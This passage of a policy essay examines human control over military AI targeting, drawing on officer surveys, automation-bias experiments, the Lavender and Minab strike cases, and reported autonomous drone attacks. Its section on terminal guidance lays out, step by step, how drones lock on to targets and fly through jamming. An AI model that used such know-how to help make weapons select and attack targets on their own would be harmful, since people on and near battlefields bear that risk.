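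Jon Askonas and Colby Howard replied in War on the Rocks that controllers who worked with drone crews came to trust them. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) also predicted that troops would learn to trust drones. The war in Ukraine has largely proved them right, since soldiers there depend on drones every day. But people fly most of those drones, so their use is little evidence of whether soldiers would trust software to choose targets near them.

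In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 officers about AI at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the armed forces train many of their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the Army was using against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including precision, autonomy and the number of civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral.

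| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Some human control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers trusted fully autonomous technology less than technology with some human control, but they still trusted it slightly more than they distrusted it. Trust fell by 0.31 when civilian deaths went from the lowest level to the highest, more than three times the 0.09 drop caused by full autonomy. The officers were warier of full autonomy in strikes than in tasks such as collecting intelligence, and one wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Adoption of the technology by China or Russia made no clear difference.

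Lushenko presents this as evidence about high-level decisions, but the scenarios describe a battlefield technology, so they are weak evidence of whether officers would trust an AI model that advises a president. They also include the number of civilian deaths, which officers in a real war wouldn't know when deciding. Because of that uncertainty, officers may want a person involved partly to guard against a bad outcome, so the survey may understate how much they care about human control.

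In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept errors in identifying targets if the technology helped the mission. Officers' reluctance may therefore weaken as these cadets are promoted, although the cadets have never had to answer for a strike.

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, analysed surveys of 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Many wrote that a person should always be responsible for lethal force, and some thought AI could give orders to machines but not to soldiers. But by autumn 2025, most favoured using AI as widely as possible, and respondents warned that limiting it to routine tasks would only help the enemy. Finland's long border with Russia may explain why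 competition mattered more to these officers than to the Americans in Lushenko's study.

The largest recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested decisions as well as opinions. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when many civilians were at risk. But Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. They seem to have distrusted unexplained advice more than machines themselves, and engineers can supply explanations. The participants also weren't working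 through a backlog of targets in a real war.

Together, the surveys suggest that officers want a person involved in killing but would give up some control for a weapon that was accurate and spared civilians. This is more consistent with wanting to avoid blame than with an absolute objection to machines.

### Force as a message

Political leaders have another reason to keep the decision, because they often use force to influence an enemy rather than destroy it. A limited strike can warn a government to stop, and holding fire can offer it a way out. Both depend on timing and on what the leader has just said through diplomats.

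The Cuban missile crisis shows why a leader may not want to be bound by a rule set in advance. On 23 October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. Four days later a Soviet missile shot one down and killed the pilot. A machine following the rule would have attacked the site, but Kennedy decided not to, because he was close to a deal and feared that a strike would ruin it.

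The Soviet officers fired that missile without Moscow's permission. Leaders in a crisis therefore have as much reason to worry about people who act on their own as about machines that do. This supports central control but only partly supports human control, because a president could keep every important decision while letting drones choose their own targets once a war has begun.

### How an error could become a war

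Automated weapons could also start a fight that neither government wants. For example, two navies might patrol the same strait with armed drones that can return fire without human approval. If one drone mistook a fishing boat's flare for a missile and shot at the nearest rival drone, the rival's software would correctly detect an attack and fire back at both the drone and the ship that launched it. The ship's defences would then respond. Only the first drone would have made a mistake, but within a minute both navies would have losses, and officers on each side would see what looked like a deliberate attack. If they feared losing the rest of their fleet, they might decide to strike a bigger target first.

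Such a fight grows if each attack provokes, on average, more than one further attack. At an average of 1.5, a single attack leads to about 58 attacks in the tenth round of replies (1.5 to the tenth power), while at 0.8 the fighting will probably have stopped by then. If each round takes five seconds, ten rounds take 50 seconds, so a person who needs two minutes to understand the situation can help only if the drones have to wait.

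That person can help without being wiser than the software. Leaving some attacks unanswered can bring the average below 1, and waiting gives the other navy time to call and say that its drone malfunctioned.

Financial markets offer an example of how a pause can help. On 6 May 2010, when computers were doing much of the trading, an important futures contract on American shares fell by about 5 percent in less than five minutes. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price recovered. However, no one can impose a pause on two navies as the exchange could on everyone trading there.

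In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, focused on two features of these weapons, their speed and the loss of human control over choices in battle. Speed is dangerous even without an error, because a government that expects to lose within minutes has a reason to attack first or to let its own machines fire without human approval. It also can't easily tell whether a rival's drones need that approval, because the difference is in their software. Both governments might prefer to keep a pause for human approval, yet each could give it up for fear of being the only one to wait.

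Hill and Gerras accept that small errors can grow quickly when many systems depend closely on one another. They still think waiting for people to decide would be a mistake in an intense war, because each delay means the next decision is based on older information. They may be right about the middle of a major war, but the argument for waiting is strongest before one starts, when a government has more to lose from an unnecessary war than from the loss of a few drones.

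The evidence for the escalation argument is thin. In a 2020 war game at RAND, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended, but this was a single game. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said concrete scenarios in which AI errors start a war are still lacking.

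Unmanned weapons can also calm a crisis, because no crew dies when one is lost. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He could call off the strike because the decision was still his. If software had launched it automatically, the fact that the drone had no crew would not have prevented it.

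### Petrov and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for keeping the decision with people, since one mistake could kill millions. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

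Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

It may be too strong to say that Petrov saved the world, as people often do, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors could have waited for the radar or doubted the warning themselves. But reporting an attack would have put enormous pressure on frightened leaders with very little time. He later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have followed the procedure. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. A person in the loop is much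 less useful if they have been trained never to question the machine.

Soviet leaders kept people in their nuclear retaliation system despite having a strong reason to automate it fully. They feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could respond, so in the 1980s they built Perimeter to allow retaliation after their deaths. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Perimeter's designers considered making it fully automatic, but the version that entered service left the final step to officers in a deep bunker.

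This restraint doesn't necessarily extend to conventional weapons. A country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can wait before responding to an attack because the submarines will probably survive to retaliate, whereas a tank crew under drone attack may not survive if it waits.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first put a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in writing after Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders saw a need for people to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows nearly the same sentence in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Only the American text adds that the leaders stressed the need to be prudent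 with military AI in general.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had made this statement for the first time, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the statement required little of either. Still, the two texts match, and each government can hold the other to its published words. Neither text includes a way to check compliance or a rule on whether AI may analyse the warning that a president relies on.

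When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he said the US and China should keep the development of AI "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He was speaking about AI in general. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

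Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC of an agreement on military decisions. His claim went much further than the previous one but had less evidence to support it. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and in the Chinese account, reported by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi again spoke of human control over AI in general.

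Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which could cover a drone's choice of a truck as a target. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A president could satisfy this later version by ordering an invasion in which drones then chose every target.

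The narrower promise is closer to covering the decisions that leaders have an obvious interest in keeping. A president wants to decide whether to start a war, but has much less reason to care who picks one truck among hundreds of targets.

### What leaders could gain by letting go

Leaders also benefit from weapons that keep their own soldiers out of danger, because voters are more likely to tolerate a war with few casualties. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its operations in Libya didn't count as "hostilities" under a law that limits wars without Congress's approval, partly because American forces faced little risk. Remotely piloted drones already provide much of this protection. Autonomy adds to that protection when jamming cuts the radio link or the enemy hunts the pilots, as Russia does in Ukraine.

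A machine might also give leaders something else to blame. Lushenko cites research showing that people tend to blame the machine when a human and a machine make a mistake together. A minister could blame a massacre on a software fault, and outsiders might never learn who set the software's limits. This would reverse the officer's incentive, because handing over the decision would become the safer choice. For now, though, manufacturers such as STM insist that a person was in charge.

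Some rulers may want armed robots because soldiers can refuse orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A ruler who wants to keep every decision could therefore have a strong reason to replace subordinates with robots that would carry out such orders.

Institutions can also change what officers want. The Pentagon promises human responsibility, but it is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Officers in that command will win promotion partly by showing that the machines are useful in combat. They will still answer for a drone that attacks a school, but they will also have to explain why expensive drones were held back for lack of permission while enemy drones attacked.

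## Whether the person who approves a strike really decides it

Officers who insist on keeping the decision to attack may end up only approving choices made by software. Critics of military AI mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but they argue that the approval often means little, because software proposes more targets than anyone can examine and people stop checking a system that is usually right. If they are correct, the number of attacks with a person in the loop overstates how much control people have.

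To really decide on a strike, a person needs four things. They need time to look at the evidence and change their mind. They need some information from outside the system that proposed the target, so they can check the proposal. They need to understand the system well enough to know what mistakes it makes and what it never checks. And they need to be able to stop the attack by refusing, without ending their career.

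People can fail these tests without any AI. An officer who approves every strike a trusted analyst recommends isn't deciding much. So the critics have to show that software makes the problem worse.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, called an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, called an error of omission. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in 1999 with students who monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, the students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students without the aid.

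Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a defence researcher, ran the largest experiment in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

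Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was well tested, they followed a human more than an AI, but when it was untested, they followed an AI more. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most.

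These figures measure reliance on advice rather than bias, because they count changes towards right and wrong advice together. The average participant also identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9 percent. Those percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent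 for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make distrust of machines a bigger problem than trust. That figure is probably too high. They say it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it includes 516 rounds for the cadets. That is nearly as many as all the easy rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice, which comes to about 524 (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and advice in four rounds out of nine). Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which cadets kept answers that already matched the AI's advice.

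In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting officer often sees the software's proposal first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view. The participants also had no backlog and no pressure from an impatient general, and the design couldn't detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of omission with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore check better software less, though it could still lead to fewer mistakes overall.

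In the Israeli experiments described earlier, by contrast, participants trusted human intelligence officers more than software. Automation bias is real, but its strength depends heavily on who is using the machine and what they know about it.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had the authority to hold fire, but a British board of inquiry found in 2004 that they had very little time and limited information for the decision. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and the jet's identification signal had probably failed. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

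The crew were free to refuse in the sense that nobody had ordered them to shoot. But a crew that holds fire against a real anti-radar missile may die, so it took more courage to refuse on a hunch than to accept what the screen showed.

The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn likewise blame a mixture of human and machine failures, and say that a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings contributed. The board wanted new displays and training to give operators more control.

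The crew that shot down an American Navy jet ten days later may not have decided to fire at all. According to Paul Scharre, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Missile defence crews will always have very little time. But the crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked radios and was poorly trained, and the Army could have fixed both problems before the war.

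### Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, a system that Israel's armed forces used in Gaza, is about whether officers examined its output at all. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software marked people as suspected militants. It had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to a Guardian report cited by UPI (2024).

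In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, a source says that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. They reportedly knew that the system, Lavender, was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. This check would catch women marked by mistake, but hardly any of the wrongly marked men. If the error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake.

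The army rejects this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people soldiers may attack. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the army also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts have orders to verify each target independently.

If +972's sources are right, the officers lacked time and independent information, though they understood how often the system was wrong. If the army's description is right, they could have passed all four tests, but an order to check doesn't prove that anyone checked. Different units may also have behaved differently.

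Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. They make this point only in a footnote, and the two explanations could both be true, because a commander who accepts a 10 percent error rate has little reason to demand long reviews. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations", which is evidence about the information reviewers saw but doesn't show how long they spent on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

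The number of targets doesn't explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person working ten hours a day could have reviewed 37,000 names in about three weeks. Thirty people could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same period. If officers really took 20 seconds, it was because their commanders didn't want to wait or didn't think the checks were worth more staff.

### The school in Minab

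Much more is known about the American strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, although the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based largely on interviews with officials involved in the investigation.

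People made the original error years before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Guard's navy still uses buildings on the same block, according to Just Security. Satellite images show that the school had walls and separate entrances by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

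Targeting staff reportedly relied on images about seven years old that didn't show the school, according to a *New York Times* finding relayed by The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the football pitch in the 2018 picture. In any case, much newer pictures existed, including one from 1 December 2025 in which Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) points out people standing in front of the walled-off building.

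Staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence. This looks like an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning as a good sign.

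CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in another program or reached other people. The difference matters for preventing another mistake, because better warnings won't help if staff ignore them.

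The Pentagon had also removed people who might have caught the error. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut several civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. That team did not review the school, partly because of a decision to keep it out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts.

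Officials have disagreed about how much to blame AI. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. By September, officials involved in the inquiry described an over-reliance on AI. These views are fairly compatible, since people created the false record and failed to correct it, and software then helped them act on it so quickly that few rechecked it. The reporting doesn't establish that an AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes.

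American planners made a similar mistake without AI in May 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. They were aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

United Nations investigators judged the Minab strike more harshly than the American officials did. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

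The people who approved the strike lacked good information and probably had too little time, and some of the staff misunderstood what Maven did. There is no public evidence on whether anyone objected or felt free to. It is also unknown who gave the final approval, how long that person spent on the file, and whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images.

### Minutes per target

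Dividing a team's working hours by the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours gives a rough estimate of how much time a team could have spent checking each one. The estimate assumes that each person works 12 hours and only checks targets, and that targets prepared before the war need no more work. One of the team sizes is 20, the number of people who matched a staff of 2,000 in the Army's exercises with Maven.

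| People checking | No targets prepared earlier | Half prepared earlier | 90 percent prepared earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 86 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 200 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 24 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 48 hours | 240 hours |

Each figure is the total working time for one new target. If three members of the 20-person team check a target in turn, each has less than five minutes. A single officer who had to approve every target would have 43 seconds for each (top row), not much longer than the review times that +972 reported. In practice commanders delegate many approvals, which gives each officer more time.

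The right-hand column is probably the most realistic, because American planners had kept files on Iran for years. It is also misleading, because the school was in one of those files, and old targets need to be checked again.

That check needn't take long. If someone on the team of 20 spent ten minutes comparing each of the 900 old targets with a recent satellite image, the checks would use 150 of the team's 240 working hours, leaving 54 minutes for each of the 100 new targets. This calculation leaves out the time the planners had before 28 February. The number of targets made mistakes more likely, but the team could still have noticed a school.

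### Decisions before the approval

Defenders of the current system reply that the final approval is only one of many human decisions. At Minab, people chose the pace of the attack, cut the civilian-protection staff and left two databases unconnected. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than the operator's bias.

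The fact that many people handle a strike file is good evidence that machines don't run the war, but much weaker evidence that somebody considered each target. Ten people provide ten checks only if they look at different information. If they all read the same database entry, each can reasonably assume that someone else verified it.

Defenders also say that training can reduce automation bias, and the West Point results give some support to this claim. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still being tested, while comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Commanders want the people who use Maven to make the same distinction.

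The experiment can't show that training produced the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. West Point selects its students, and cadets choose a military career, so they may have differed from other young people before their training. Knowing more about AI didn't predict who would resist wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether participants were cadets or civilians. The cadets had also never spent a night assessing real targets.

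Software design also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best designs make users verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. This is a reason for caution about the Israeli finding that more detailed information made people as willing to trust software as human officers, since greater willingness to approve helps only when the recommendation is right.

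After the strike on the school, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The functions have already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. They should give reviewers better information, but they could also strengthen a habit that contributed to the disaster, relying on Maven to flag bad intelligence. Staff who were wrong to expect this before now have a good reason to, and may check unflagged intelligence less carefully.

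### The records that would settle the dispute

Armed forces could answer much of this with figures on how often officers refuse proposed targets and how long they spend on each one. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, the rate reported for Lavender. If officers refuse only ten, they have missed at least 90 of the errors, and the critics are right about that unit. If they refuse 120, including most of the 100 errors, their review is a real check.

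A low refusal rate doesn't by itself prove that officers review strikes poorly, because the list may contain few errors. An army can tell only if it knows how many errors the list contains. Airport security software occasionally adds the image of a fake weapon to an X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could run a similar test by putting a few known schools and bakeries on its practice lists and counting how many its officers catch, first at a normal pace and then at the pace of the first day in Iran.

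The records should also show how often superiors overruled refusals and what happened afterwards to the officers who refused, because otherwise nobody can test whether officers were free to say no.

Targeting software can easily log when an officer opens a file and when they approve it, so armies may already have some of these figures. No army is known to have published them. The Senate's proposal to record the data and logic a system uses to choose targets would show what the software did, but not how long a person looked at the result.

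The Minab investigation may contain some of the answers. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and by early December there was no public sign of it. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might not start soon.

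## The case that combat will push people out of the decision

The American planners who put the school in Minab on their target list could have taken longer to decide, because a building doesn't move, but a drone pilot whose video is breaking up has to act immediately. Some ministers and generals think that in a war between well-equipped armies, most decisions will become as urgent as the pilot's, and that people will then stop making them, whatever their governments have promised.

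Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, argued in May 2026 that a human should be in the loop but that forces must be able to remove that person if they have to, since "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop" (Financial Times, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until President Zelensky dismissed him that summer, told The New York Times that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them will be protected, in an interview quoted by Razomua. *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general and former head of the CIA, told the House of Lords in September that unmanned operations would grow enormously once forces were free of the "constraint" of human pilots.

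Ukraine's losses help explain this. Besides the brigade that lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, The Cipher Brief describes another that lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. It also says that pressure from Russian drone units in Kursk became so severe that Ukrainian forces withdrew. A wounded operator may wait one to three days for evacuation, and replacements are scarce because many frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have.

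People are also slow. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, which is more than one a minute, and people still check them. The Cipher Brief argues that when a mass of drones is heading for a city, requiring a person to approve each interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules.

### How terminal guidance works

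Jamming is the most common reason for giving a drone's software more to do. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies used for the pilot's commands and the drone's video, or for satellite navigation. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, reports that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, often as the drone descends towards its target.

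Terminal guidance gets a drone through those last few hundred metres. A typical attack with a small drone goes like this:

1. A reconnaissance drone finds a vehicle, and a pilot flies an attack drone towards it, watching live video.
2. The pilot confirms the target and locks on to it. With ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on the size of a bar of soap, this can happen from about a kilometre away.
3. The software stores what the target looks like and finds it again in each new frame of video. If it drifts left in the picture, the software steers left.
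4. The drone enters the jammed area and the pilot's screen goes blank. The camera and computer are both on board, so the drone keeps following the target and correcting for wind.
5. It hits the target and explodes. Ukrainian crews expect a hit within what they call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably hit the tank but perhaps not its weakest point.

When a pilot locks a drone onto a tank from a kilometre away, the drone takes about 45 seconds to arrive at 80 kilometres an hour. If jamming blocks the pilot's signal within 300 metres of the tank, the drone flies the last 14 seconds without contact. The pilot decided to attack less than a minute before impact, but nobody can call off the attack during those 14 seconds if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank.

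Guidance helps even without jamming. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and the drone travels about 45 to 65 metres in that time. This makes a moving lorry very hard to hit by hand.

The published success rates differ mainly in their starting points. Bondar's estimate for CSIS is a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, while Kirichenko (2025) gives a rise from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. Both may be right, because front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Kirichenko's starting point looks like that of a highly skilled pilot. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in high ones. But they fit CSIS's finding that crews often need only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight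 or nine. A crew would need about eight drones per hit at a success rate of 12 percent, and between one and two at 75 percent.

### When the drone does the searching

A drone that looks for its own target can use much the same camera, computer and recognition software. Before launch, people load a list of things to attack, the boundaries of the search area and pictures of the terrain. The drone finds its way by comparing the ground below with the pictures. Once the drone reaches the area, its software scores how closely each object in view resembles something on the list. When a score is high enough, the software locks on and the drone makes its final dive as before.

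With terminal guidance, a person has looked at a particular lorry and decided to destroy it, while a drone that searches for its own target starts with only a description of lorries. If terminal guidance fails, the drone usually loses its target and hits a field, but a searching drone can fail by locking on to the wrong lorry.

Jamming doesn't force an army to make this change. A drone can navigate without any signal and still need an operator to select its target (Outlook India, 2026). Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands where radio can't. A drone has to search for a target itself only when the operator can't see the target at all, for instance because jamming covers the whole approach.

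The technical step from one kind of drone to the other is small. ZIR's makers are already working on a version that could fly to a zone without communications and find and attack targets there. Resilience Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry wanted to put machine vision in all of its frontline drones. An army that did this would have huge numbers of drones that a software update might turn into autonomous weapons.

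### Three reported attacks

The first case to attract wide attention was the reported use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 by forces allied to the government in Tripoli. A UN panel described it the next year but did not say whether the drones killed anyone. The panel's report was good evidence that a drone able to attack without a link to an operator was in Libya, but weak evidence that any drone there attacked that way. The manufacturer denies that any did.

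The second is a claim by Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In June 2026 he told New Scientist that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten small drones in "Terminator mode" towards the Russian lines. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones went to the area around Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed" of the drone.

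Unusually, someone in the drone business is admitting to such an attack instead of denying it. But the drones sent back no video, so the evidence that the two men died and that these drones killed them must have come from another source, and nobody has published it. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones, and he told the story at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. His company has not repeated the trial. Kyiv has not confirmed the attack, and its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without people, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) explains. The claim is plausible because the technology existed in 2024, but it rests almost entirely on Kokhanovskyy's word.

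The physical evidence is much better for the Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others used in the city. They found Nvidia computers but no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering by radio. The computer held unencrypted pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code showing what the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers recovered from two of the drones were its own. The conclusion that software picked the final target still comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it.

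The three cases differ a good deal in how much people left to the software:

| Attack | What people chose | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Where and when to send the drones | Possibly which vehicles or fighters to hit |
| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | The area, the moment and the instruction to attack everything | Each thing the drones attacked |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | One particular petrol station and the kinds of object to hit | Which object there to hit, most likely a propane tank |

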